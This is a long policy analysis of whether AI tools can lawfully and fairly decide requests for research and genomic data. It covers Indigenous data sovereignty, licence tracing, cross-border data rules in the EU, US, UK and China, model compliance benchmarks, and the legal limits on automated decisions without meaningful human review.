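In an Australian Welcome to Country, an Indigenous elder welcomes visitors to the land. Alterator, Maddox and colleagues (2025), in *What teachers need to know before using AI for Indigenous education*, write that ChatGPT might respond to a request for a Welcome by saying that only an elder can deliver one and offering a template for an acknowledgement instead. They object to the template because an acknowledgement should be personal. A better model might give better advice about acknowledgements, but even if it wrote a flawless Welcome,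 nobody entitled to welcome the visitors would have done so.

Even a model's correct prediction that a council would approve a request does not count as permission, just as it doesn't for individual patients. A council can also negotiate conditions, such as a say in how researchers describe the nation, a report in its own language, or help with a clinic. If software approves the request on the council's behalf, the nation loses its chance to negotiate, even if the council would have said yes.

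Holding a request needs less authority than approving it, because a hold can end as soon as the community answers. But if nobody follows up, the hold has the same effect as a refusal. *Perspectives on Genetic Research*, a survey of Navajo community members, describes the Navajo Nation's moratorium on genetic research but also says that tailoring medicines to patients' genes holds great promise. The Navajo Nation should decide whether to give up such benefits, and a repository's software should not make that choice for it by leaving requests in a queue.

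### Tools that communities control

A community can authorise an AI tool to decide on its behalf, just as a person can authorise an agent. For example, a council might let software approve requests for diabetes research from two universities the council knows, but require it to hold all other requests and report each approval. The council could first test the software on the council's past decisions, and could withdraw permission at any time. For a nation of 650 people with few staff, this could be the only practical way to handle a steady flow of requests. But it would be wrong to insist that a community use AI. Indigenous participants in an Australian study by ADM+S, a research centre, expressed limited trust in AI, and many were clearly willing to refuse it.

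Some of what such a system would need already exists in New Zealand. Te Hiku Media, a Māori tribal radio station, wrote its own licence for its language recordings and turned down companies that wanted to buy them, according to Azin and colleagues. The team of Māori and non-Māori specialists that developed Rakeiora, a genomics platform, built *tikanga*, or Māori customary rules, into its design, according to the computing organisation NeSI. A team member told GA4GH that one of those rules is Māori governance over Māori data. Two New Zealand organisations developed the Aotearoa Genomic Data Repository to follow the principles of Māori data sovereignty, according to Genomics Aotearoa's *Data sovereignty in action*. The repository became a certified partner of the labelling hub in 2026, Local Contexts announced.

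None of these appears to let AI approve requests, but they show that communities can set a system's terms from the start, which is easier than correcting a finished product that a university has bought.

### Who speaks for a community?

A community's approval of an AI tool must come from people with the authority to give it. The Havasupai have a recognised government, which makes those people easier to identify, but the Tribe and its members still brought separate cases. A federal court dismissed the claims the Tribe had made on its members' behalf. The settlement paid individual members and returned the blood to the Tribe.

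Often the answer is less clear. A council may disagree with elders, some knowledge may belong to one family or only to women, and a patient may have ancestors in three nations with different rules. In the study of African stories, the representatives of the Xichangana-speaking community agreed poorly even with each other. An AI system that averaged their views might produce a position none of them held. According to the Navajo survey, its respondents did not represent the whole tribe, and a model trained on such surveys would be no more representative.

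AI can help find the relevant bodies, compare their published rules and show where those rules conflict. If it then chooses which body's rules to follow, it takes a side in the community's politics. A reasonable default is to ask the people's recognised government first and let that government say when a family or a group of elders must also agree.

People with a rare disease or followers of a small religion can suffer the same stigma as a tribe, but they usually have no government or other body that can approve research for all of them. By contrast, Azin and colleagues describe Indigenous peoples as rights holders with the authority to decide, not merely as interest groups. For a patient group, the data access committee can consult several organisations and publish their advice, but the committee still makes the decision and takes the blame if it goes wrong.

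## Can AI work out which contracts and which countries' laws apply?

A project can break a contract or a law even if every participant and community has agreed to it. A drug company may control the data, a licence may rule out commercial use, or a government may restrict which countries the data can go to. Language models can read contracts and statutes quickly. But which contracts and laws apply depends on who employs the researchers, who owns the companies involved and where people log in, and the documents often leave these facts out.

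### Contracts, sponsors and trade secrets

A model can extract the permitted purpose, the end date and the rules on publishing results from a data use agreement. It also needs the rest of the file, because a later amendment may have extended the agreement, or a letter from the data's owner may have allowed something the original text forbids. An agreement binds only its parties, so a tool also needs information on whether a researcher who joins the project late works for one of them.

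In drug trials, the company that pays for the trial, known as the sponsor, usually controls the data under its contracts with the hospitals. A doctor who collected the records may therefore need the sponsor's permission to reuse them, even if the patients have consented. A consent form that lets the sponsor share data with other researchers doesn't oblige it to share, so an AI tool that read only the form would approve requests that the sponsor could lawfully refuse.

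The company may refuse because the data contain trade secrets. Broadly, information is a trade secret if it has commercial value because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A "confidential" stamp is evidence of one such step. But if the company's scientists presented the same dosing results at a conference, the results are no longer secret. AI could search for such disclosures, though it couldn't determine how carefully the company guards the file.

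Sponsors have a reasonable case for some secrecy, since a competitor could use the results of an expensive trial to develop a rival drug. But patients took risks in the trial partly to add to medical knowledge, and a company can use secrecy to hide disappointing results. A tool can identify which passages a sponsor wants to withhold and what reason it gives, but the sponsor, a regulator or a court should decide whether that reason is good enough.

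### Licences that disappear along the way

A dataset's licence sets the terms on which anyone may use it. Those terms should still apply when someone trains a model on the dataset and someone else builds that model into an application. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 such chains, from datasets and models on the sharing site Hugging Face to applications on GitHub.

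Permissive licences, which allow almost any use, survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time. Share-alike licences, which require anyone who adapts the work to release it on the same terms, survived in only 739 of 15,678 chains (4.7%). Every other type of licence with substantial conditions survived less than 7% of the time. When a condition disappeared, the next label in the chain was usually permissive.

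In 62.3% of the chains, at least one dataset, model or application had no declared licence, which by default leaves all rights with its creator. For example, 1,656 applications use the text model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which is labelled with a permissive licence. Of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no licence and three have share-alike terms. A tool that checked only the model's label would report that a hospital could use the model freely.

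These figures describe labels, and a lost label is not always a breach, because it is debatable whether a model inherits every condition on its training data. The sample also covers popular models that declare their training data, but only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face do so. For the others, a tool cannot trace the model back to its training data.

Even the first label in a chain may be wrong. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) worked with legal experts to trace datasets back to their authors. It found that 66% of the Hugging Face licences examined were in a different use category from the author's licence, often a more permissive one. A program that read those labels perfectly would therefore have given the wrong category about two times in three. Careful tracing also identified many missing licences, cutting the share of datasets with an unspecified licence from more than 72% to 30%.

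There appears to be no published error rate for language models that read dataset licences and trace them through derived datasets. The audits mostly used scanners, fixed categories and manual checks to measure how often people lose or mislabel licences. Existing software handles the easier task of checking common licences. *SetGo* (2026) describes a tool that checks a dataset's licence against a standard registry of more than twenty common data licences and copies the conditions into the dataset's public description. Jewitt and colleagues found 765 different licence labels and could not match 495 of them to any recognised licence, although these affected only about 12% of the chains.

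Language models would be most useful for those unusual licences, such as a hospital's own "academic use only" terms. Researchers could use the 2023 audit to test a model by giving it the original web pages and comparing its answers with the experts' categories. They could count the cases where it missed a restriction separately.

An accurate record of how data was licensed matters even if the data is used lawfully. In a case about pirated books, a US court held that Anthropic's training on the books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the resulting settlement cost the company $1.5 billion and required it to destroy the pirated datasets. A medical team could likewise hold an unlawful copy of a dataset that it uses for a lawful purpose.

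### Sending data out of Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts transfers of personal data to organisations outside the European Economic Area. Remote access can count as a transfer, so the rules can apply even if the data stays on a server in Frankfurt but a colleague in Boston can open the files. Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million in 2025, largely because staff in China could access European users' data remotely. TikTok appealed the decision.

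A tool would have to work through several steps:

1. It checks whether the data are personal. If they are not, the transfer rules do not apply.
2. It checks whether the EU has recognised the destination as protecting data adequately.
3. If the EU has not, the sender needs a safeguard, usually a set of standard contract clauses, and must assess whether the destination's laws would undermine it.
4. If no safeguard works, a few narrow exceptions remain, such as the person's explicit consent to the transfer.

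In the second step, checking a list of approved countries can give the wrong answer, because an approval may not cover every organisation in a country. The EU's 2023 decision on the United States covered only organisations that joined a certification scheme, and most universities are not eligible to join. A model that applied the rule "the United States is approved" would get a transfer to a Boston university wrong.

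The first step is harder. Trial records usually carry a code instead of a name, and the company keeps the key. In September 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that coded data can be personal for the organisation with the key but not for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. To decide whether the data is personal for the Boston lab, a tool would need to know what else the lab holds. Even then, lawyers could disagree about genomes, because they can be matched to relatives.

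The UK has similar transfer rules. The minister Jarvis (2025), in *Genomics*, told Parliament that anyone sending health data abroad needs safeguards, including a risk assessment if the UK does not recognise the destination's protection as equivalent. Government guidance specifically on genomic data has also been in place since 2 July 2026. According to the Department of Health and Social Care, it applies to government-funded holders of such data and covers what they should consider when they receive applications from abroad. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) welcomes the guidance and describes an approach built on secure research environments and controls on international access.

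To apply the guidance, a tool would need to know who funds the repository, where the applicant works and how the applicant would access the data. If a project departs from the guidance, the tool should report that the project needs to explain why but has not necessarily broken the law, because the guidance sets out what the government expects.

### US limits on countries of concern

Two sets of US rules restrict access from China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. They overlap, but different facts trigger them.

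| | Justice Department rule | NIH access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Large collections of Americans' sensitive data | Data in NIH's controlled-access repositories |
| Minimum size | For genomes, more than 100 people | None |
| Who cannot have access | The six governments and "covered persons" linked to them | Institutions located in the six countries |
| Facts a tool needs | Each person's residence and employer, each company's owners, and all related transfers in the past year | The institution's location |

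NIH's test is fairly easy to automate, but the Justice Department's is much harder because a covered person can be anywhere. A scientist visiting Munich who is still on the payroll of a Shanghai hospital counts as one, and so does a company in Singapore if Chinese companies own half of it. The Justice Department's rule also covers de-identified data. It exempts work done under federal grants, so NIH's own ban matters more for many NIH-funded projects.

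Universities are sometimes slow to act on such rules. *UCLA to limit data sharing with 'countries of concern'* (Daily Bruin, 2026) reports that UCLA announced a review process in October 2026, about 18 months after the Justice Department's rule took effect. The announcement also covered a separate NIH policy on biological samples. Software that checked for new rules and listed the projects they affected could have shortened the delay, if the university kept an accurate record of its foreign partners.

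NIH also introduced its repository standards in stages. From 24 September 2025, repositories had to register and block users from the six countries. Rules on access requests followed on 1 November, and rules on deposits, security and public reporting on 25 February 2026. The standards apply only to NIH-supported repositories that store data long term or provide access to them, that review requests in advance, and that use federal employees for the review. A tool could check these criteria from a repository's records. A repository that cannot comply may move its data to one that does or, according to NIH's guidebook, close access until it can.

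In December 2025 NIH also proposed a Controlled-Access Data Policy, still pending, for all the human data its funding produces. Genomes, protein data, personal health data, individual trial records and scans of the head would need controlled access. Researchers could share them openly only if participants had explicitly agreed and the institution judged the risk very low, or if federal law or an international agreement allowed it. Data already shared would need a risk assessment but not necessarily new controls.

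Comments closed on 18 March 2026, and NIH published them in April as *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026). NIH does not appear to have issued a final policy by early December. A tool that treated the proposal as law would block some open sharing that NIH still permits, while one that ignored it could help a team design a study that soon needs changing.

### China's rules on human genetic resources

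China regulates both biological samples and the genetic information researchers get from them. Foreign organisations may not collect or store Chinese samples in China or send them abroad. They may use the samples in research only if they work with a Chinese institution and the National Health Commission approves the project, according to Xinhua's *China issues revised rules on management of human genetic resources* (2026).

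Under the rules of the Ministry of Science and Technology (2023), a Chinese institution had to notify the government and submit a backup copy before giving genetic information to a foreign organisation. It did not need to give separate notice if the information came from an approved collaboration whose contract let both sides use it. The rules also required a security review for data on the genomes or exomes (the protein-coding parts of the genome) of more than 500 people, and for data on certain families or regions.

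A tool would therefore need to know where the samples came from, how many people the data cover, what the existing approval allows and who controls the recipient. Control may have become easier to determine. Gu, Zheng and colleagues, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explain that the 2023 rules treated a company as foreign if foreigners had significant influence over its decisions, for example through a veto. A draft published in May 2026 would treat a company as foreign only if foreigners own at least half of it.

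The Chinese draft's test is simpler for software to apply, but it can conflict with the American one. If an American company and a Chinese company each own half of a joint venture, the draft would treat the venture as foreign, while the US rule would treat it as Chinese. The US rules also count Hong Kong as part of China, but Gu and colleagues found the draft unclear on whether a Hong Kong institution without mainland control would count as foreign.

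The two countries also protect different data. The official text of the National Health Commission's draft covers genetic sequences and the disease information linked to them, but leaves out data that are purely clinical or consist only of images or protein measurements. The draft would not cover a set of head scans with no genetic data, but NIH's proposed policy would control it. Software therefore cannot use one country's definition of "sensitive data" to decide what another country protects.

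China published the final rules on 11 November 2026, and they took effect the same day. Xinhua's Chinese-language report describes a chapter on providing information abroad that includes simplified procedures, but it doesn't give the number of genomes that triggers a security review or the final test for foreign control. Anyone who needs those details has to check the new text, because the 2023 rules and commentary on the draft are not safe substitutes.

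### Keeping up with the changes

Within 15 months, all of these rules or proposals appeared:

| Date | Change | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | NIH repository standards | Fully in force since 25 February 2026 |
| December 2025 | NIH's draft Controlled-Access Data Policy | Comments published, apparently no final policy |
| May 2026 | Chinese ethical guidelines on human genetic data research | Issued |
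| July 2026 | UK guidance on genomic data | Current |
| November 2026 | China's revised rules on genetic resources | In force since 11 November |

A language model has little information about events after its training, so one trained in 2025 would present China's 2023 rules as current. Web search helps, but the model could then present the draft's proposals as law, because Gu and colleagues' commentary is detailed, in English and easy to find.

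A university can partly remedy this by keeping an approved collection of current legal texts, each with its date and status, and requiring the tool to cite the version behind every answer. When a rule changes, the software can find earlier answers that relied on the old version. Someone still has to maintain the collection and decide what happens to projects that began under the old rules.

### How well do models apply data protection law?

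A model may recite the GDPR's transfer rules and still fail to notice that remote access is a transfer. Exams are better at measuring recall of the rules than the ability to recognise when they apply. *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (2025) gave ten models certification-style exams for privacy and AI governance professionals. Such questions usually include every fact needed for the answer, so even a high score is limited evidence that a model could handle a real access request.

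*Safety Compliance* (2025) came closer to testing whether AI can apply the law. The researchers generated 1,012 artificial cases from GDPR provisions and trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to judge them. One version averaged 75.7%, and another with additional training averaged 77.3%. The scores for two chapters of the GDPR are directly relevant to research data.

| Part of the GDPR | First version | With additional training |
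|---|---|---|
| Transfers abroad | 81.0% | 90.5% |
| Special situations, including research | 54.2% | 79.2% |

The improvement is less certain than it looks. The transfer scores match 17 and 19 correct answers out of 21, so two cases may account for the whole difference. The research scores match 13 and 19 out of 24. The cases were also built from the rules, which probably makes it easier to see which rule applies. Much larger models would presumably do better, but a real request may involve four laws without naming any of them.

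*AIReg-Bench* (2025) had ten models rate 120 excerpts of documentation for compliance with the EU's AI Act, and compared their ratings with those of human experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the experts' median rating on all but seven excerpts. This is a good result, but it concerns a different law, and a one-point difference could matter if it separates compliant from non-compliant. Some models also tended to give higher ratings than the experts did. In a data access review, such leniency would lead to releasing data that should be withheld.

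*From Regulation to Implementation* (2026) had models draft impact assessments, which the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced stable and nearly complete drafts, and most models did better when the prompt gave more context. But on average the drafts included the mechanisms for ensuring compliance less than half the time. Some models also left out which organisations control or process the data, which must be known to tell whether a transfer is taking place. The scores measured whether the required fields were present, so a complete draft could still be wrong.

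*EADC* (2026), a larger test from September, put 4,435 compliance questions to 24 models, including GPT-5.5. Only 1,149 of the questions were based on scenarios. Including the required points counted for 60% of an answer's score, and avoiding prohibited ones counted for 40%. An empty answer would therefore score 40%, since it contains nothing prohibited, so a university choosing a tool should look at the two parts separately.

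None of these tests appears to cover the US rules on countries of concern or China's rules on genetic resources, and none seems to measure whether a model detects that a decisive fact is missing. A tester could easily add this by removing the recipient's location from a transfer case and checking whether the model requests it or assumes one.

### One model, three countries' data

Imagine that labs in Munich, Boston and Shanghai want to train a model to predict which melanoma patients will respond to a new drug. They have three sources of data:

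- a German company's trial with 1,200 patients
- the 3,000 genomes from our imaginary melanoma study in dbGaP
- a Shanghai hospital's cohort of 800 patients, with their genomes

The labs plan to put everything on a shared server in Munich. They will start from an existing open model, and the German company hopes to sell the result. We assume all the patients' consent forms allow the research.

| Question | What the answer needs | Why |
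|---|---|---|
| May the Shanghai lab open the US data? | Documents | NIH bars institutions in China, so the answer is no |
| Does the trial contract allow outside labs to train a model, and who would own it? | Documents | The contract should cover both points, and if it doesn't, the company has to agree to new terms |
| Does the Chinese cohort need a security review? | Documents | With 800 genomes, it did under the 2023 rules, so the tool must check the November 2026 text |
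| May the company sell a product built on the open model? | Missing facts | The label may allow it, but the training datasets may be undeclared |
| Does anyone in Munich or Boston also work for a Chinese institution? | Missing facts | Staff lists often leave out second jobs and visiting posts |
| Where will people log in, and who can reach the server to maintain it? | Missing facts | Remote access may be a transfer, and a contractor may be abroad |
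| Are the coded trial records personal data for the Boston lab? | Legal judgement | It depends on how realistically the lab could identify someone |
| Does the trained model count as Chinese genetic information? | Legal judgement | The draft definition covers sequences and linked disease data, and does not mention trained models |
| Can the Shanghai lab take a full part in the project without the US data? | Legal judgement | US and Chinese requirements pull in opposite directions |

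A tool with the right documents could reject the plan within minutes because of the first row. It could also warn the team that blocking the Shanghai lab's access to the US files isn't enough, because NIH's limits on sharing trained models mean the lab can't receive the finished model either.

The last row is the hardest. Under the 2023 Chinese rules, the partners in an approved collaboration had to report how the Chinese side had taken a substantive part throughout. NIH's rules would keep the Chinese partner away from most of the data and from the model. A lawyer might argue that the Shanghai lab can take part fully in the Chinese portion of the work, but the National Health Commission would have to accept that argument.

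AI could help the team redesign the project. For instance, Munich and Shanghai could train a model on the German and Chinese data alone, and Boston could test it on the US data and publish only average results. The Shanghai lab would then never receive US records or a model trained on them. The project would still need Chinese approval, a basis for sending the German data to Shanghai, and permission to send the model to Boston. The team would also have considerably less data to train on, with 2,000 patients instead of 5,000.

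The redesign also depends on how the labs use Boston's results. If they test the model once, little information about the US patients reaches Shanghai. If they adjust the model after each of 50 tests, it gradually learns from the US data, and NIH could reasonably object. The texts do not specify how many rounds are too many, so the team should ask NIH before training starts and keep the reply with the agreement. A tool could draft that question and a list of facts for each lab to confirm.

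## When does the law require a human decision?

None of the main European or American rules explicitly bars software from approving a request for research data, but several give the decision to a committee or a public body, which in practice means people. How much those people may leave to a program depends partly on whose rights the decision affects, which can include both the participants and the researcher who applied.

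### The GDPR's limit on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant ways. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, read this as a ban, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. The ban has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Solely automated decisions based on health or genetic data are allowed only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest, and the organisation must add safeguards.

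Suppose our imaginary melanoma study were in Germany, and a program released the patients' records to the researcher without anyone looking at the request. That would be an automated decision, but it is unclear whether it would significantly affect the patients.

The usual examples of a significant effect are an automatic refusal of credit or of a job. A patient whose coded record is one of 3,000 in a secure research environment loses nothing comparable and will probably never notice. But the patient can't undo a release, and if a copy leaks, the harm could last for life. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, one factor is whether a decision has a prolonged or permanent impact on someone. Access inside a secure environment probably wouldn't have such an impact, but sending out copies of psychiatric records might. No court appears to have ruled on this question.

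Article 22 is also a poor fit for tools like DUOS, because it mainly concerns software that evaluates individuals, and these tools only compare a dataset's codes with a request's codes. A repository would come much closer to what Article 22 prohibits if it released records based on a model's predictions of whether each patient would agree to a project, because the GDPR's definition of profiling includes predicting someone's personal preferences.

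The researcher may have a stronger claim under Article 22 than the participants. If software rejects an application after assessing the applicant's qualifications and employer, it has evaluated a person, and the refusal could end a project or lead to someone losing a job. A repository that automates only refusals, because refusing seems safe for participants, could therefore still face Article 22 claims from researchers.

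### When a recommendation counts as a decision

A repository might try to avoid Article 22 by having a committee sign off whatever the software recommends. The SCHUFA ruling limits this strategy.

A woman known as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, passed on negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score but would not reveal how it had weighed the factors, and it argued that lenders made the actual decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because lenders drew "strongly" on it. Otherwise OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone, since SCHUFA would not have had to give one and the lender did not know how the score worked.

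The ruling set no percentage at which a recommendation becomes a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes that the ruling rests on the German court's factual finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. If a tool advised an access committee to reject 200 applicants and the committee rejected 199, a court might find the situation similar. But a committee that read all 200 applications carefully could agree with a good tool just as often, so it would need records of how its members reached their decisions to show that they had not simply relied on the tool.

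The comparison with SCHUFA is closest when one organisation rates researchers for many repositories. A repository that runs its own tool is responsible for both the recommendation and the decision, so a court could ask directly whether its committee really decided anything. In either case, the final decision must still affect someone significantly, and heavy reliance on a tool does not by itself give a harmless data release that effect.

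In November 2025, the European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22, in a package separate from the AI Act amendments described below. Anyone relying on these conditions should check whether that wording has become law.

### Does the AI Act cover access tools?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. Its aim is to "prevent or minimize the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights" (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025, *AI and Human Oversight*). Developers must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, override it and stop it. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, and monitoring a system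 while it runs can be enough.

A tool that reviews requests for research data is probably not high-risk. The Act applies that label to certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and to uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. The closest entry covers public authorities' decisions on essential benefits and services, including healthcare, but permission to analyse a dataset is hard to describe as an essential benefit.

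The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, supports this reading. Its introduction discusses bias in "other AI systems", meaning those outside the high-risk class, and cites tools that assess applications for public permits or licences as an example. The passage is explanatory and does not classify any tool, but a data permit fits the description well.

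Monitoring tools are less clearly exempt, because Annex III includes systems that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. If a university responded to leaks like UK Biobank's by using AI to watch its own staff for suspicious logins or exports, it might have to comply with Article 14, even though it would not have to for a tool that approved the same staff's requests.

Nobody has to comply yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules for AI in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August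 2030.

Two lighter duties already apply to tools outside the high-risk class. A chatbot that explains a study to patients must make clear that it is an AI, unless this is obvious. Organisations that use AI must also support their staff in learning about it. Before the amendments, they had to ensure that staff knew enough about it, so the law now requires less of a repository whose committee members do not understand the software they use.

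### The European Health Data Space

The European Union's regulation on the European Health Data Space (EHDS) requires hospitals, registries, biobanks and others to make health data available for research and certain other purposes. Each country must set up at least one health data access body, a public authority that issues permits. These rules apply from 26 March 2029, according to a guide for data holders from SPMS (2025), a Portuguese health ministry body. They apply to genetic and clinical trial data from 2031.

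The system relies mainly on a right to opt out, so the access body checks a request against a list of purposes in the regulation rather than a consent form. The list settles some questions that consent forms leave open. For instance, it explicitly includes training AI systems as part of health-related scientific research. Countries may add stricter safeguards for genetic data and biobanks.

Before issuing a permit, the access body must also find that the data are necessary and proportionate for the purpose, that the applicant is qualified, and that the safeguards against misuse are sufficient. It has to weigh risks to national security too. It must give reasons for any refusal and publish all its decisions.

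| Step | Time limit | Possible extension |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant supplies missing information | 4 weeks | None stated |
| Access body decides on a complete application | 3 months | 3 months |
| The same decision for public health authorities | 2 months | 1 month |
| Data holder delivers the data | 3 months | 3 months |
| Access body makes the data available | 2 months | A longer period if the access body sets one |

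A researcher could therefore wait eight months for the data without anyone missing a deadline. A program that decided instantly would shorten that wait by at most three months.

#### What the regulation leaves open

The regulation contains no rule on whether software may decide on a permit. It bars researchers from using the data to automate decisions about individuals, but this applies to what they do after they get access. It requires access bodies to check every file a researcher wants to download, without specifying whether a person or a program does this.

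Other provisions suggest that the legislators expected people to make the decisions. Access bodies must have enough staff and expertise, and their staff must act independently and in the public interest. The Commission's 2022 proposal would have granted a permit automatically if an access body missed its deadline, but the final regulation dropped this.

The procedure for "trusted" data holders is the closest parallel in the law to using AI. A hospital with suitable expertise can assess requests for its own data and propose a decision within two months. The access body then has two months to decide and is not bound by the proposal. If the access body may not simply defer to an expert hospital, it would be odd to let it defer to a program. This is an argument by analogy, and a court might not accept it.

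National law may require a human decision where other laws do not. Germany's general law on administrative procedure allows a fully automated decision only if legislation permits it and the authority has no discretion. Finland allows automation where a case needs no individual judgement, or where an official has already made that judgement. Deciding whether data are "necessary and proportionate" usually takes judgement, so full automation would be hard to justify under either law.

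#### Checking forms and judging projects

Juuti, Amorim and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline for health data access bodies on the procedures and formats*, divide the review of applications into pre-screening and assessment. Pre-screening checks that an application is complete and makes basic sense, for example that attachments open and the start date comes before the end date. Juuti and colleagues encourage access bodies to automate many of these checks but think that pre-screening as a whole cannot be fully automatic. In the assessment, the access body considers whether the project meets the legal criteria.

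Their guideline also states that the substantive quality or relevance of an application "cannot be assessed automatically". This makes more sense as advice about what an access body should rely on than as a description of the technology, because a language model can now produce such an assessment in seconds. The guideline is expert opinion and is not binding.

Even pre-screening can have serious consequences. An access body may reject an application that is still incomplete after four weeks, and under the guideline this procedural step needs a documented reason but no formal decision. If software wrongly flagged a research plan as missing and nobody checked, the application could be rejected without anyone considering the project.

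Some of the criteria are vague. In *European Health Data Space implementation* (2026), the European Patients' Forum objects that the regulation never defines "public interest", one of the grounds for access, and that countries could interpret it differently. Someone would have to choose an interpretation before a program could apply the term, as with "commercial use". The Forum wants patients to have a formal role in that choice through advisory boards.

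It also predicts a huge rise in applications and warns that short deadlines will leave too little time for ethical review. The 30-working-day deadline it cites is for publishing decisions the access body has already made. The concern is still reasonable, because three months is a short time for a small authority to decide hundreds of complicated applications, and that pressure will make automation tempting.

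### Ethics boards in the United States

The Common Rule, the main US regulation on federally funded research with people, is more specific about who decides. An ethics board must have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. For a full review, a majority of members must attend, including a non-scientist, and a majority of those present must approve the study. For many low-risk studies, the chair or an experienced member can approve the study alone, but only the full board can reject it.

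A program could summarise the application, find gaps in the consent form and draft the board's letter, but it could not cast a vote or act as the experienced member. The regulation requires members to have professional competence and sensitivity to community attitudes. Although it does not explicitly require them to be human, counting software as a member would take a very strained reading of those requirements.

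The Common Rule has its own form of broad consent for reusing identifiable data. If researchers rely on the exemption for such reuse, an ethics board must determine that the new study falls within what participants agreed to, which is almost exactly the question that consent-matching tools try to answer. One experienced board member can make this determination, perhaps with a tool's help, but the institution can't leave it to the tool.

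Software can make more of the decisions where the Common Rule doesn't require review by a board. Some low-risk studies are exempt from full review, and for many of these the regulation doesn't specify who decides that they qualify. In 2015 the US government proposed an online tool that would have used a researcher's answers to decide whether a study was exempt, and institutions could have relied on the result. The final rule of 2017 left the tool out, partly because nobody had built it yet. An institution could still automate some of these decisions, but federal guidance advises against letting researchers judge whether their own studies are exempt. An automated form comes close to allowing this if researchers can fill it in to get the answer they want.

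Much dbGaP research uses de-identified data and so generally falls outside the Common Rule. For those projects, the data access committee may be the only group outside the applicant's university that reviews the request.

### NIH's data access committees

Under NIH's current standards, an algorithm can advise a data access committee but can't replace it. This requirement comes from NIH policy, which is much easier to change than a statute. US courts generally let agencies delegate decisions to their own staff but are wary of delegation to outsiders. Whether an agency's own software counts as staff, an outsider or merely a tool is unsettled, so an applicant rejected by software might have grounds to challenge the decision in court.

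A 2025 memo from the White House budget office requires federal agencies to provide human oversight and a way to appeal when AI is the "principal basis" for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on someone's rights or safety. This test resembles the one in the SCHUFA ruling and raises the same difficulty: it is unclear whether releasing de-identified data affects participants' rights enough to count.

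### Official guidance on AI in ethics review

There seems to be little official guidance on how ethics boards may use AI. A US federal advisory committee issued recommendations in 2022, but they cover the review of studies that involve AI, not the boards' own use of it. The January 2026 paper on research oversight that found few AI applications trained for ethics submissions still called for guidelines.

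The nearest official rules concern grant applications and don't directly cover ethics boards or access committees. In 2023, NIH banned its peer reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, mainly because uploading an application would breach confidentiality. European Commission guidelines advise researchers not to use generative AI substantially when evaluating proposals.

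The confidentiality argument applies to both, since their files contain unpublished research plans, but it is weaker when the model runs on the institution's own computers. A board that wants to use AI today therefore has to write its own policy, which should ideally state which documents members may give to a model and whether the minutes must record its use.

### What makes a review meaningful

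European regulators and courts have had to decide when human involvement is real enough that a decision is no longer "solely" automated. Under guidelines that data protection authorities first adopted in 2017, token involvement is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Similarly, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement.

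Authority means that the reviewer can overrule the tool in practice. A committee member who needs a manager's permission to reject the tool's advice does not fully have this authority. Kandikatla and Radeljić argue that overseers need enough independence to challenge an AI system's output and should not treat it as an infallible expert.

The reviewers' competence was an issue in a Dutch case about Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software detected possible fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but in 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court found their involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge they had. An access committee should therefore be able to show that its members understand both consent forms and the tool's typical mistakes. For example, a geneticist who doesn't know that language models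 can miss restrictions in consent forms may not check for missed restrictions.

The reviewer also needs more than the recommendation. If the screen shows only "melanoma research: approve", a committee member can't tell that the lab actually wants to study tanning. The reviewer should have access to the full request, the original consent wording, and a list of anything the tool could not find.

The law is least specific about how long a person must spend reviewing each case. Neither the European guidelines nor the Common Rule sets a minimum, and the EHDS deadlines are all maximums. The National Institutes of Health's *Proposed Collection; 30-Day Comment Request; NIH Information Collection Web Interface and Forms* (2026) estimates that a university's signing official spends 30 minutes on each access request, and another 30 minutes certifying that a new dataset is suitable for sharing. These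 are estimates of time spent on paperwork, and nobody is required to spend that long. But a committee member who approves 40 recommendations in an hour has an average of 90 seconds for each, which is not enough to read a 15-page consent form. A court could reasonably doubt that the member reviewed anything.

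## Do human reviewers catch AI errors, and how should the work be divided?

A law can require people to review a tool's advice, but the review protects participants only if the reviewers notice when the advice is wrong. Data access committees have little experience of checking such advice, because most still assess requests manually.

### What committee members want from software

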